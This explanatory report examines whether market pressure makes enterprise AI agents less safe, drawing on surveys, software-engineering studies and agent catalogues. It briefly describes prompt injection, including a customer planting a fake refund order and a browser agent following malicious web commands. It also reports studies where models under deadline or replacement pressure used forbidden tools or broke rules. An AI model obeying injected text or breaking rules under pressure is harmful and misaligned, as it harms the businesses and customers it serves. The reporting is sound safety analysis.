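# Does time-to-market pressure make enterprise AI agents less safe?

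## Enterprise agents, who builds and buys them, and what the question asks

An enterprise agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions in a company's software, such as editing records or running code, with limited human direction. Companies use these agents for work such as customer support, sales, IT requests and programming. Most of the products appeared or gained their main abilities in 2024 and 2025, and vendors compete to supply them quickly. The claim that this hurry makes agents less safe describes a chain of causes from a buyer's deadline to an event in that buyer's systems.

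An online retailer of kitchen equipment might want an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent's software passes the message to a language model, along with written instructions, mainly the refund policy, and a list of tools. Tools are operations the model can request, such as looking up an order, reading a customer's record, issuing a payment or sending an email. The model first requests the order lookup. The software runs it and returns the result to the model, which then makes another request, perhaps to check how many refunds the customer has had that year. After a few rounds, the model requests a payment of £38, the software sends it through the payment system, and the customer gets an email. A chatbot running on the same model could only have explained the policy, leaving an employee to send the money.

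The term "agent" has no settled definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, requires among other things that a system reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, work from a general goal without step-by-step instructions, and have permission to change things as well as read them. The refund agent meets those requirements. The index leaves out products built for a single field, which the broader term "enterprise agent" includes.

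### Who makes which safety decision

Up to three companies are involved in the refund agent. The model developer trains the language model, and most of the agents in the catalogue run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The developer tests the model before release, for example on how readily it gives dangerous help or follows malicious instructions, and trains it to refuse some requests. It does both without knowing that a kitchen retailer will connect the model to a payment system. The developer also decides when to release new versions and withdraw old ones.

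The agent vendor builds and sells the product. Its engineers write the software that runs tool calls and connects to customer records and payments. They choose how to test the product as a whole, such as checking whether it refunds the right order when a customer has placed two, or what it does when the payment system fails halfway through a transaction. They also decide which controls to offer and their default settings. Sometimes the vendor is also the model developer. OpenAI, for example, trains GPT and sells AgentKit, a product for building agents.

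The buyer is the organisation that purchases the agent, connects it to its own systems and decides when it goes live. A retailer, for example, sets the agent's permissions (whether it can see every customer's record or only that of the person writing in), the approval steps (such as requiring a person to confirm any refund above £100) and the monitoring (who reads the log, and how often). The retailer also puts its own refund policy into the instructions, so it partly determines how the agent behaves.

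HubSpot's Breeze, a product for assembling business agents from templates, is an example of this split. The buyer fills in fields in prepared instructions. Actions need a person's approval by default, but agents that start automatically, such as when a record changes, can run in the background without it. The underlying model comes from OpenAI, and the buyer does not choose it. Staufer and colleagues call the deployed agent a joint product of the platform and the business, because HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect how the model behaves. They found that people similarly set the triggers and limits for other enterprise agents at the design stage, and the finished agents then often run without human involvement. Seven of the 13 enterprise products in the catalogue describe guardrails that the buyer can set up but no sandboxing, which would confine the agent to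 a sealed-off environment.

Much therefore depends on buyers, and many say they are not ready. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes, and 21% reported mature governance for agents. Such governance means limits on which decisions an agent can take alone, live monitoring, and an auditable record of the agent's actions. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* similarly recommends giving each agent its own credentials, only the access its task needs, full logging and a named owner. It also recommends starting with small tasks that have approval steps and a way to roll changes back. Both firms sell advice to such buyers, so they have some interest in finding them unprepared.

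### What "safety" covers

For the refund agent, safety covers three kinds of failure. The first is a harmful action that nobody intended, such as refunding £380 instead of £38, paying the wrong customer, or deleting a record while trying to correct it.

An agent may also have a security weakness that lets an outsider steer it. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it does not reliably distinguish between them. A customer can exploit this by including in a complaint a fake order from the retailer's management to refund every purchase since January. Security specialists call this technique prompt injection. In 2025 they found that Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, could follow commands written on a malicious web page.

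Another failure is being unable to stop or reverse damage. Suppose that at two in the morning the agent starts paying each claim twice. The loss depends on whether an alarm goes off, whether someone can halt the agent, and whether the retailer can recover the money. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four others, including HubSpot Breeze and IBM's watsonx, even though these agents run autonomously. On some enterprise platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

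Job losses, deliberate misuse by the buyer, and clumsy answers that harm nobody are separate matters.

An incident is an event in which a deployed agent causes or nearly causes harm, such as data loss, data exposure or an unauthorised action. For example, it is an incident if an agent requests a £4,000 refund on a £40 order, even if an employee rejects the request. A weakness demonstrated only in a laboratory is not an incident, however serious it is.

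### How agents differ from ordinary software

Ordinary software can also pay the wrong customer, and companies have decades of experience testing it. Three features of agents make that experience harder to apply to them.

An agent's outputs vary between runs. A conventional refund program applies a written rule, so the same order normally gets the same answer each time. A language model usually generates text by drawing each next word from a set of probabilities, so the same complaint can lead to a refund on one run and a refusal on another. A passed test is therefore evidence about the failure rate, and rare failures take many tests to find. If a refund agent fails on one request in 1,000, a team that runs 200 independent trials has about an 82% chance (0.999 to the power of 200) of seeing no failures. It would need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 2,000 refund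 requests a day, the retailer would have about two failures daily. These estimates also assume that the trial requests resemble real ones, which is hard to arrange before any customer has used the agent.

A developer can replace the model underlying an agent while the product keeps its name. The vendor's earlier tests then cover only the previous version, and the vendor has to repeat them or trust the new model without retesting. Nine of the 30 catalogued agents let users choose among models from different providers, which multiplies the combinations that need testing. Because so many products share a few model families, a fault in one family can also affect many buyers at once.

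Some actions cannot be undone. A retailer can correct a wrong entry in a record if it kept the old one, but it may never recover money paid to a fraudster, and it cannot take back a customer's address once a stranger has seen it. Conventional software also takes irreversible actions, but a programmer has usually specified the conditions for each one in advance. With an agent, the model's output determines whether the conditions count as met at the time of the action.

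### How many companies use them

In early December 2026, 25.0% of American businesses used AI of some kind, and 28.2% expected to use it within six months. Lichtenberg (2026) reported these figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, and Goldman Sachs took them from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explained that the survey goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in any of their functions during the previous two weeks. A shop that had a chatbot draft one advertisement could answer yes, so the 25.0% figure is at best an upper limit on the share of businesses with agents.

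It is also sensitive to wording. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees said yes in September 2025. The bureau then broadened the question, and the share was about 30% by February 2026 and 40.7% by October. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the question has used "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The December figure probably rests on this new wording, which may have changed some answers.

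Estimates of AI use depend just as much on which firms are counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, put the share of firms using AI at 18% around the start of the year, but at 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported 39.7% for the information sector in early May and around 14% for retail. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees were using at least one AI technology in June 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, put the figure at 69%.

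The most useful figures on agents come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 respondents by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. The survey defined agents as systems based on foundation models (large general-purpose models) that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. In smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Because these are answers to a consultancy's survey and not official statistics, the contrast between large and small companies is more trustworthy than either percentage. Forrester is more sceptical of such answers. Three-quarters of enterprise leaders told the firm they were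 adopting agents, but only a small minority had anything much beyond a chatbot in meaningful production.

### The four premises

Time-to-market pressure is the commercial incentive to release a product sooner than the vendor would if delay did not reduce sales. The question is whether an agent released under that pressure is less safe than the same agent released later. Whether the agent is safer than the employee who previously did the work is a separate question. The argument that pressure makes agents less safe has four premises. No known study has tested all four together for enterprise agents, so each needs its own evidence, some of it from ordinary software and other industries.

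The first premise is that buyers' urgency becomes schedule pressure on vendors. Buyer urgency is a willingness to reward early delivery or to go live before finishing one's own checks. Schedule pressure is the gap between the time a team says the work needs and the time it gets. Suppose the retailer wants refunds automated before Christmas and promises the contract to whichever vendor can start on 1 October. If the winning vendor's engineers ask for fourteen weeks and get nine, the schedule pressure is five weeks. Evidence against the premise would be that vendors set release dates by something other than buyers' requests, such as a rival's launch or an investor's target, or that buyers usually chose a better-tested product over an earlier one.

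The second premise is that schedule pressure cuts testing and leaves more escaped defects, which are faults that testing missed before release. A vendor five weeks short might skip its trials with hostile customer messages. It might instead drop a feature, such as refunds in foreign currencies, and test the rest in full. If most vendors did that, the premise would fail. It would also fail if hurried projects had no more faults than unhurried ones of the same size and difficulty. The comparison has to hold difficulty constant because difficulty is a confounder, a factor that affects both time pressure and safety. Hard projects run late and contain more faults even if the hurry itself does no harm.

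The third premise is that less thorough testing leads to more incidents in deployed agents. This doesn't always follow, because a defect that testing missed may go unnoticed for years, or an approval step may catch its effects every time. The premise would be doubtful if less thoroughly tested agents had no more incidents, for the same amount of work, than thoroughly tested ones, or if most incidents came from something no vendor's test could have covered, such as a retailer giving its agent access to the entire payments account. Raw incident counts can't test the premise, because they also depend on how widely agents are used. If the share of large companies scaling agents rises from 27% to 40% in a year, incidents could easily rise by half with no change in how safe each agent is. Urgency can also do harm on the buyer's side, as when the retailer switches on automatic payments a week before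 its own trial ends. An incident of that kind is weak evidence about the vendor's testing.

The fourth premise is that procurement requirements do not cancel the effect. These are conditions that a buyer sets before or in a contract, such as test evidence, certification, audit rights or liability for losses. The retailer that insists on 1 October may also refuse to sign without seeing the results of 3,000 trial refunds. The premise would be false if vendors facing such conditions tested as thoroughly in a hurry as they did with time to spare, and their agents had no more incidents as a result. A certificate that covers only how the vendor stores data would not show this, because it does not cover how the agent behaves when a customer asks for a refund.

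## Time pressure, frequent release and competition are different things

A vendor that "rushes" an agent to market may be giving its engineers too little time, releasing new versions every week, or racing a rival. These often occur together, but any can occur alone. The argument that pressure makes agents less safe depends on engineers having too little time, so evidence about weekly releases or strong rivals is only indirectly relevant.

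### Measuring schedule pressure

Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003), in *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, measured schedule pressure as the share of a team's estimate that someone else removes:

schedule pressure = (team's estimate − imposed schedule) ÷ team's estimate

Time pressure can be measured as the fraction of a team's estimated time that its managers cut. The engineers building the retailer's refund agent asked for 14 weeks and got nine, so their time pressure is (14 − 9) ÷ 14, or about 0.36. A fraction makes projects of different sizes comparable, since losing five weeks matters far more to a 14-week project than to a two-year one. Nan and colleagues assumed that values lie between 0 and 1, because customers seldom add time to an estimate. They applied the formula to projects from 1984 to 1994 at one large IT company and found no significant effect on quality,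 though they acknowledged that their sample was small.

The formula depends on an accurate estimate. A team that expects a cut can ask for 20 weeks when it needs 14. If it is then given 14, the formula gives 0.3 even though the team has enough time. Teams also underestimate the work. *Dynamics of Agile Software Development*, by van Oorschot, Sengupta and van Wassenhove, uses a computer simulation of a team of 4.9 people with 260 working days to write satellite software. The team expects the work to take 945 person-days, or about 193 working days, but 35% of the tasks are unknown at the start, and the true figure is at least 1,485 person-days, or 303 working days. The formula registers no pressure because nobody has shortened the schedule, yet the team ends up working overtime. Van Oorschot and colleagues instead divide the days required by the days available and treat any result above 1 as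 pressure. The ratio for this whole project is about 1.17.

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and concluded that errors in cost estimation appear to be the usual cause of time pressure. A vendor's engineers can therefore run short of time even when no buyer has hurried them, which makes a team's lateness weaker evidence of market pressure. Poor estimates and market pressure can also combine, because a salesperson who wants the contract has a reason to prefer the lowest estimate.

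### Pressure as people feel it

Psychologists usually define time pressure as a perception that time is scarce for the demands of the task. Basten (2017), in *The Role of Time Pressure in Software Projects*, uses this definition but notes that researchers have no generally accepted one, which he partly blames for their conflicting results. Two teams facing the same 0.3 can feel different amounts of pressure. Engineers who have already built five refund agents may find 14 weeks ample, while a new team may not know where to begin. Kuutila and colleagues cite a similar contrast from accounting, where professionals performed better under time pressure and students performed worse.

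Some researchers also distinguish between pressure that people feel as a challenge, which makes a goal seem important and reachable, and pressure that they feel as a hindrance, which gets in the way of the goal. One survey that Kuutila and colleagues describe measured challenge pressure with items such as the importance of finishing the project on time, and hindrance pressure with items such as constant task switching and an impossible schedule. Several other items didn't clearly fit either group.

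The formula measures something close to an impossible schedule, but a project can be important without being short of time. A team might therefore report strong challenge pressure even when the formula gives a value of zero. Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they call pressure a challenge because it helped people reach their goal, then use that label to explain why it helped.

A team can reach its goal without building a safe product. The same review describes research in which lack of time makes people concentrate on the immediate task and neglect longer-term aims. That can stop engineers from polishing features nobody needs, but it can also lead a motivated team to perfect the refunds that the retailer will see in a demonstration and postpone work on handling hostile customer messages.

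### Releasing often

Release frequency is how often a vendor ships changes to users. Frequent release need not involve schedule pressure, because a change that is not ready can wait for the next release. It may even relieve pressure, since missing a weekly release delays a feature by only a week, compared with a year under a yearly schedule.

In 2011 Mozilla moved its Firefox browser from major releases roughly a year apart to one every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared versions from both periods. Under the shorter cycle, users did not experience significantly more bugs after release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster. However, the browser crashed sooner after users started it.

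The change also affected testing. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues, 2013) examined 312,502 runs of 1,547 test cases, most of them manual, from 2006 to 2012. Mozilla had run the whole set of tests for its traditional releases. Its testers covered less for rapid releases, but they tested the riskiest features and the functions that a change might have broken more thoroughly. Mozilla also found it harder to sustain a large community of volunteer testers, so it hired more contractors.

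So testing became narrower without a clear rise in bugs, though the project also paid for extra testers. This result comes from one browser and may not carry over to agents. Narrow testing works when engineers can tell which functions a change could affect, but a new underlying model could affect anything an agent does.

The simulation by van Oorschot and colleagues seems to point the other way. Work cycles of about 50 working days gave better results on errors, time and cost than the 20-day cycles common in practice. But each cycle in the model ends in a deadline, so shorter cycles mean more deadlines. Exhaustion in the model builds up from one peak of pressure to the next, and errors rise with it. The model also assumes that pressure raises the error rate, so its results are not evidence that it does. It does illustrate the difference between having a fixed amount of work due every month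 and releasing whatever is ready.

### Speed and stability in the DORA surveys

Wider evidence comes from DORA, a research group at Google Cloud that surveys people who build software. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. It measures delivery in two ways:

- Throughput is how many changes a team can move into live use over a period. It combines the time from finished code to live use, the frequency of deployments (the moments when changes go live) and the time a team needs to recover from a failed one.
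- Instability is how badly deployments go. It combines the share that need immediate repair with the share that a team makes, unplanned, because of an incident.

DORA concludes from its survey that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth. It sorted respondents' teams into seven profiles. Two of these, with 20% of respondents each, combined better-than-average throughput with low instability. Another 15% of respondents were in stable but slower teams, and 7% were in teams that were both slow and unstable. Across all respondents, about 23% said their organisation deployed at least once a day, and about 38% said that more than 16% of changes degraded the service and needed repair.

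Several practices let a team have both. If one change in 100 contains a serious fault, a release that bundles 60 changes has about a 45% chance of containing at least one, and when something breaks, engineers have to search all 60 for the cause. A team that releases the same changes separately will introduce just as many faults on average, but each time it will know which change to withdraw. Such teams also tend to automate their tests, monitor the live system and rehearse withdrawing a change, because doing this work by hand every day would be impractical.

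Agents benefit less from this arrangement than most software does. Withdrawing a faulty version does not recover money it has already paid out, and catching a rare failure takes thousands of trials, which are hard to repeat every day.

These findings don't show that deadlines are harmless. The eight factors behind DORA's profiles include burnout and friction at work but not schedule pressure, so a fast team in the survey may have had all the time it asked for. Skill and good tools are also confounders, because they can make a team both fast and reliable. The survey compares different teams, while the claim about pressure is about what happens when the same team loses six of its 20 weeks. The instability measures also count repairs regardless of the damage, so a deployment that exposes 10,000 customers' addresses counts the same as one that breaks a button.

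DORA's findings on AI-assisted coding show that higher speed does not always come with stability. They concern engineers who use AI to write software, which 90% of respondents did in some part of their work, and not the safety of agents as products. In 2024, greater AI use was associated with lower throughput and lower stability. In 2025, it was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. The 2025 result compares people with the same traits, environment and processes who differ in how much they have adopted AI (quoted in RedMonk, 2025). Unmeasured differences could still account for some of the gap, and respondents were reporting on their own work. The tools have also changed since mid-2025, when 61% of respondents never let AI work in the background as an agent.

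The evidence for 2026 is patchier. A blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), cites several figures from a later DORA report on the return on investment in AI. Incidents per pull request (a proposed change to the code) rose by 242%, monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%, and, in the report's model, the share of changes that fail rose from 5% to 6%. The two incident figures can hardly describe the same teams over the same period, because the number of pull requests would have had to fall by about half, and the post describes AI adoption as increasing output. The rise in the failure rate is easier to interpret. If a vendor went from 100 changes a month to 200 while its failure rate rose from 5% to 6%, its failed changes would rise from five a month to 12, mostly because of the higher volume.

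Some companies have adapted their controls to that volume. Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled with AI, and the company changed its testing, monitoring and ability to reverse releases (InfoQ, *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development*, 2026). *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) covers more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August 2026. Confident Commit is the newsletter of CircleCI, which sells the service that performs such runs. Success rates on the main version of customers' code had recovered from a five-year low, and teams were running more checks each time, yet most were not delivering any faster. Instability seems to depend partly on whether testing keeps up with output, although code that passes its tests can still fail in use.

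### Competition

Competition exists when a rival could win the sale. It may lead a vendor to ask its engineers for an earlier release date or for fewer failures, and economic models of competition allow for either. Which one it asks for depends largely on what buyers can see before they sign. The retailer can easily see that one refund agent is available in October and another in January, but it would need a long trial to see that one fails on one request in 1,000 and the other on one in 10,000.

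Competition can also change how a vendor works without imposing a deadline. In DORA's 2024 research, competitive pressure was a key reason for adopting AI in software development, and interviewees described a fear of being left behind. A vendor that adopts AI coding tools for this reason may produce more changes than it can check, even if every project has a generous schedule.

A vendor can release very often without schedule pressure. For example, it might update its support agent every evening but hold back any change that fails its tests. If the agent then exposes a customer's data, the tests may have been too narrow, but a deadline didn't cause the failure. If managers expect every engineer to finish something each day, however, the vendor has a daily deadline as well as a daily release. What happens to unfinished work shows whether there is such a deadline.

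Another vendor gets three years for a project that its engineers think needs four. The pressure is (4 − 3) ÷ 4, or 0.25, close to the pressure on the 20-week project cut to 14 weeks. The vendor releases once and may have no rival, for example if a government has already chosen it as the supplier. A distant deadline does not remove the pressure. In a project with a single final deadline, van Oorschot and colleagues expect the pressure to build towards the end, when teams usually do much of their testing.

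A third vendor postpones its launch because a rival's agent has deleted customers' records. Here, strong competition lengthens the schedule. If the engineers asked for 20 weeks and now have 26, the formula gives −0.3, which is outside the range Nan and colleagues assume. But the same event could lead a different vendor to launch early to win the rival's unhappy customers. The delay improves safety only if the vendor spends some of the six extra weeks on testing or repairs.

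### Deadlines in an agent's instructions

Time pressure can also come from the agent's instructions, as when an employee of the retailer tells the refund agent to clear every claim by noon. This deadline affects the model's output while the agent is running, so it is a separate cause from pressure on the vendor's engineers, who may have had all the time they wanted.

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) found in *PropensityBench* that models break rules more often under simulated pressure of this kind. They gave models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks with a permitted tool that always returned an error and a forbidden tool. They then sent up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, using one of six kinds of pressure, such as time, money or a threat to replace the agent. By the highest level of pressure, the models had used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of scenarios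 on average. Without pressure messages, the rate for o3 was about 2%.

The 46.9% covers six kinds of pressure, only one of which was time, so it does not isolate the effect of deadlines. Each new message also gave the model more turns, up to 156 in all, and a single use of the forbidden tool at any point counted as a failure. Some of the increase may come from repeated errors and extra chances to fail.

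Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks that conflicted with a rule, such as reaching Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying. GPT-4o followed 71% of the rules under low pressure and 55% under high pressure, while its task completion rate rose from 61% to 69%. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the percentages are a poor guide to agents on sale in late 2026. The link to the vendor's schedule is indirect. A team short of time may test its agent only on solvable requests made without pressure, and would then not learn how the agent behaves when a user adds a deadline.

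## Whether buyers' urgency reaches the vendor

Surveys suggest that many large companies deploy agents faster than their own security teams can check them. But the surveys mostly cover what happens inside the buyer, so they do not on their own establish the first premise, that buyers' urgency shortens the time vendors have to build and test. A vendor may have finished and fully tested an agent a year before a buyer rushes to install it. The case for the premise rests mainly on how contracts work.

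### How a buyer's deadline could reach the engineers

A buyer's urgency reaches the vendor most directly through a promised launch date. The retailer writes 1 October into the contract, perhaps with a penalty for each week of delay, and the vendor's engineers get nine weeks instead of 14. But the date may not reflect the buyer's urgency, because a salesperson may have offered it to close the deal when the retailer would have accepted November.

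A vendor can also feel pressure before it has any customers. If retailers sign with the first adequate product, a vendor that launches in January loses every retailer that chose in October. It may lose them for years, because a retailer that has connected one agent to its orders, customer records and payments would have to redo that work to switch. This early pressure depends on buyers being unwilling to wait and on a demonstration being enough to convince them that a product is adequate.

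Vendors sometimes sell features that do not exist yet. The retailer asks whether the agent can refund in euros, the salesperson says it will by launch, and the engineers hear about the promise after the retailer signs the contract. If euro refunds add six weeks to the engineers' 14-week estimate and the schedule stays at nine weeks, the pressure rises from 0.36 to (20 − 9) ÷ 20, or 0.55.

A successful pilot can also lead a buyer to rush the vendor. In a retailer's small trial, the agent might handle only British orders under £50, with an employee confirming every refund. The directors like the results and want the agent running across the whole business next month. The vendor now needs to test larger refunds, foreign customers and operation without an employee watching, and the trial's success makes a month seem reasonable to both sides.

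A buyer that skips its own review may give the vendor more time. Suppose the agent has to go live on 1 October and the retailer's security review takes six weeks, so the vendor must deliver by 20 August. If the retailer drops the review, the vendor's engineers can keep working until 1 October. The danger is that the vendor has less incentive to test because it no longer expects anyone to examine the results, which is a different problem from schedule pressure.

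How much a buyer's urgency affects the vendor depends on the product. A vendor building an agent for one large retailer will be under full pressure to meet that retailer's deadline, but a single HubSpot customer has little influence over when the company releases a new version of Breeze.

### The Economist Enterprise survey

The survey closest to the premise appears in *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), a press release from Economist Enterprise, the arm of The Economist Group that serves businesses and governments. In the survey, 90% of respondents said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. Economist Enterprise surveyed 804 decision-makers at vice-president level or above between December 2025 and January 2026, in Australia, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Spain, the UK and the US. All worked at organisations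 that had annual revenue of at least $500 million and already had agents running in their systems.

Economist Enterprise attributes this to competitive pressure to adopt agents. It gives percentages for most of its findings but none for this one, so the explanation appears to be the researchers' inference and not something respondents reported. Even if the explanation is right, it concerns competition among buyers to adopt agents and doesn't show whether vendors release them sooner as a result.

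The 90% figure also compares how fast companies deploy agents with how fast their security teams work. By this measure, a company that installs two agents a year is deploying too fast if its security team can evaluate only one. The figure could therefore reflect understaffed security teams or missing methods as much as hurry. This is consistent with another result, that 88% believed agents introduce new types of risk that existing controls were not designed to manage. "Evaluate or govern" also covers two jobs, and a team might have examined an agent carefully before launch but have no way to monitor it afterwards.

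Most of the other findings concern recovery after something goes wrong:

- Two-thirds of organisations lacked full visibility into their agents.
- Only 30% had robust, fully tested ways to roll back an agent's actions, and 43% said their recovery processes left out some agents or some types of incident.
- Although 95% had targets for recovery time, nearly half of those targets were informal or loosely defined.
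- One in four regularly reported recovery performance to senior leadership.
- 73% had defined the minimum configuration their business needs to keep operating, but fewer than half of these tested it regularly.

The organisations spent 55% of their cybersecurity budgets on prevention and 45% on response and recovery. Nearly all had already had a disruptive incident involving an agent and had evidently kept using agents. These findings describe the buyers' own preparations, but do not show when vendors had to deliver or what they left untested.

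Rubrik supported the study and featured it in the opening keynote of its conference. The company sells software that monitors agents, limits what they do and undoes their mistakes, and the study's recommendations (better visibility, faster recovery, regular testing) closely match its products. A Rubrik executive said in the release that two-thirds of organisations cannot tell what their agents did five minutes ago. The survey supports a weaker claim, since a company with complete logs for nine of its ten agents would also lack full visibility.

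Other surveys give different estimates of how many organisations can fully see what their agents do. Rubrik Zero Labs (2026), Rubrik's research unit, surveyed 1,625 IT and security leaders, of whom 23% reported full visibility into their agents, according to Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*. Illumio, another security company, found that 49% could fully see and audit every action an agent took. The Economist Enterprise figure implies about a third. The questions and samples differ, but the estimates vary too widely for any single one to be reliable. In the Rubrik Zero Labs survey, 86% expected agents to outpace their organisation's security guardrails within the next year. This is a little hard to reconcile with the 90% of a different group who said, some months earlier, that deployment had already outrun their security teams.

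### Buyers who hurry their own installation

Illumio's survey contains a clearer sign of buyers moving quickly. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the survey covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets, and that 70% of organisations had delegated to AI decisions that required human approval a year earlier. The figure does not measure how important those decisions were. The retailer would count towards the 70% if it raised the threshold for human confirmation of refunds from £100 to £500. That change takes a minute in the settings, and the vendor may never hear of it.

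Some of the problems inside buyers come from unclear responsibility and have little to do with time. The software company Splunk surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff for its 2026 report on monitoring. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, reported that 38% said their organisation had not clearly decided who was responsible for monitoring AI, and 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible for it. In the retailer's case, giving the vendor five more weeks would not determine which department reads the log.

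Slow approval can lead teams to act hastily. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations in 23 industries over nine months. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, reports that several of these organisations applied review processes designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. When a two-week experiment must wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for it. Fortune (2026) likewise described employees deploying agents within their own departments, often without anyone keeping track of them across the company.

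In such a company, procurement is slow but the staff are in a hurry. When a team signs up for an existing product on its own, the vendor gets a sale but has no delivery date to meet. AWS has an interest in quicker approvals because it sells the computing that many such projects run on. Still, interviews of 45 to 60 minutes are better than a percentage for finding out why people avoid a review.

A quick review can still be a good one. The Brazilian bank Bradesco sorts proposed uses of AI by asking whether they involve personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. The combination of answers determines the risk level and the set of controls. A retailer with a similar scheme could approve a reply-drafting agent in a day and still spend six weeks reviewing one that pays refunds, without demanding earlier delivery from either vendor.

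### Pressure from boards and executives

HFS Research (2026) surveyed 545 senior executives at Fortune 2000 firms, and 92% believed agents would fundamentally change how their organisations carry out work. In a survey by the consultancy PwC, 88% said their companies planned to increase AI budgets that year because of agents, and over a quarter planned increases of 26% or more. MIT Sloan reported that another 44% of organisations planned to join those already deploying agents.

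There is less evidence about pressure itself. Deloitte surveyed 501 leaders involved in agent projects at American organisations and interviewed 20 executives and specialists. It wrote that most organisations were under pressure to move from experiments to production, and that many were struggling to make a workable plan for doing so. SecurityBrief reported that boards and senior executives were pushing for wider adoption in areas such as customer service and software development, but this was background in a news story, not a survey result.

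*The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG, is a better guide to competitive motives. It is based on a survey of more than 2,000 people and interviews with executives. Among respondents from organisations leading in the use of agents, 73% expected the technology to change their organisation's ability to differentiate itself, compared with 53% of those whose organisations had not adopted agents (BCG, 2025). People may come to value a technology after their employer has bought it, so the gap doesn't show that competitive motives cause adoption. The 53% may matter more for vendors, because these organisations have yet to buy and about half of the respondents in them think their competitive position is at stake.

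Executives who believe agents matter aren't necessarily in a hurry to buy one. In PwC's survey, 71% agreed that AI able to think and learn as broadly as a person would exist within two years. Executives who believe this put pressure on a vendor's schedule only if they respond by buying at once, for fear of falling behind. They might instead wait, since next year's product should be much better and waiting would save the company from paying for installation twice.

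Executives' excitement is weaker evidence of urgency than a buyer's willingness to give something up for an earlier date. If most buyers took an agent in October knowing that a much more reliable one would arrive in January, the premise would have strong support. Expectations and budget plans don't show whether buyers would make that choice. Vendors also hear that buyers want security. Buyers say in surveys that they want security controls, and JPMorgan has written an open letter urging its suppliers to give security at least as much priority as new products.

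### Buyers who move slowly

Many companies are in no position to press vendors for speed. Dev Rishi, Rubrik's general manager for AI, met executives from 180 companies over four months. Based on his account, Fortune (2025) reported that adoption was slowing "to a crawl" because companies cannot move fast without trusting agents, and trust takes a long time to build. This contrasts sharply with the survey that Rubrik later supported, although both accounts serve the interests of Rubrik, which sells controls for agents.

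Forrester finds that uncertain returns keep companies in pilots, because most cannot justify wider use beyond narrow efficiency gains. Companies also delay commitments while their teams debate whether to subscribe to a ready-made agent, hire an integrator to assemble one, or build their own. A company that is still deciding has not yet chosen a vendor or given one a deadline.

Limits on access also slow adoption. PYMNTS's *Half of Automated Firms Move Fast on Agentic AI* reported that 98% of product leaders were not ready to give agents access to core systems. It found that 20% of technology companies, 7% of goods companies and 4% of service companies were using agents or planned to. However, the share of service companies with no plans to adopt agents fell from 100% in June to 30% in August, so the sample was probably small or the answers poorly considered. In a survey of American senior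 leaders by the accounting and consulting firm EY, 89% said that built-in human intervention would always be crucial. That view concerns how agents should run, and a company could hold it and still want an agent soon.

Caution also seems to go with success. Bayiates, writing for Deloitte, reported that companies succeeding with agents started with lower-risk uses, built up their controls and then expanded deliberately. Well-run companies may be both more patient and more successful for other reasons, though, so this doesn't prove that patience works.

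These findings conflict less with Economist Enterprise's than they first appear to, because a market can include both many slow buyers and a group of early adopters in a hurry. Economist Enterprise surveyed only companies that already had agents in use, so it left out those that had abandoned a pilot or never started one, unless they had another agent running.

A few urgent buyers could set the release date for everyone. Suppose a vendor has 40 prospective customers for its refund agent. Thirty-four expect to spend the next year on pilots and don't mind whether the product arrives in October or November. The other six want it live before Christmas and will go elsewhere if it is five weeks late. At £50,000 a contract, the delay could cost the vendor £300,000. If the vendor releases in October to keep those six, all 40 get a product that has had five weeks less work. The patient buyers can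 at least let the others find the faults first.

A long pilot can either help or hinder a vendor's work on safety. Six months of real refund requests, each checked by an employee, would test an agent better than any cases the vendor could invent. But a pilot may bring in little money, and a vendor that fears losing the customer when the budget year ends may spend those months adding features that show the customer a return.

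### Other reasons for a vendor to hurry

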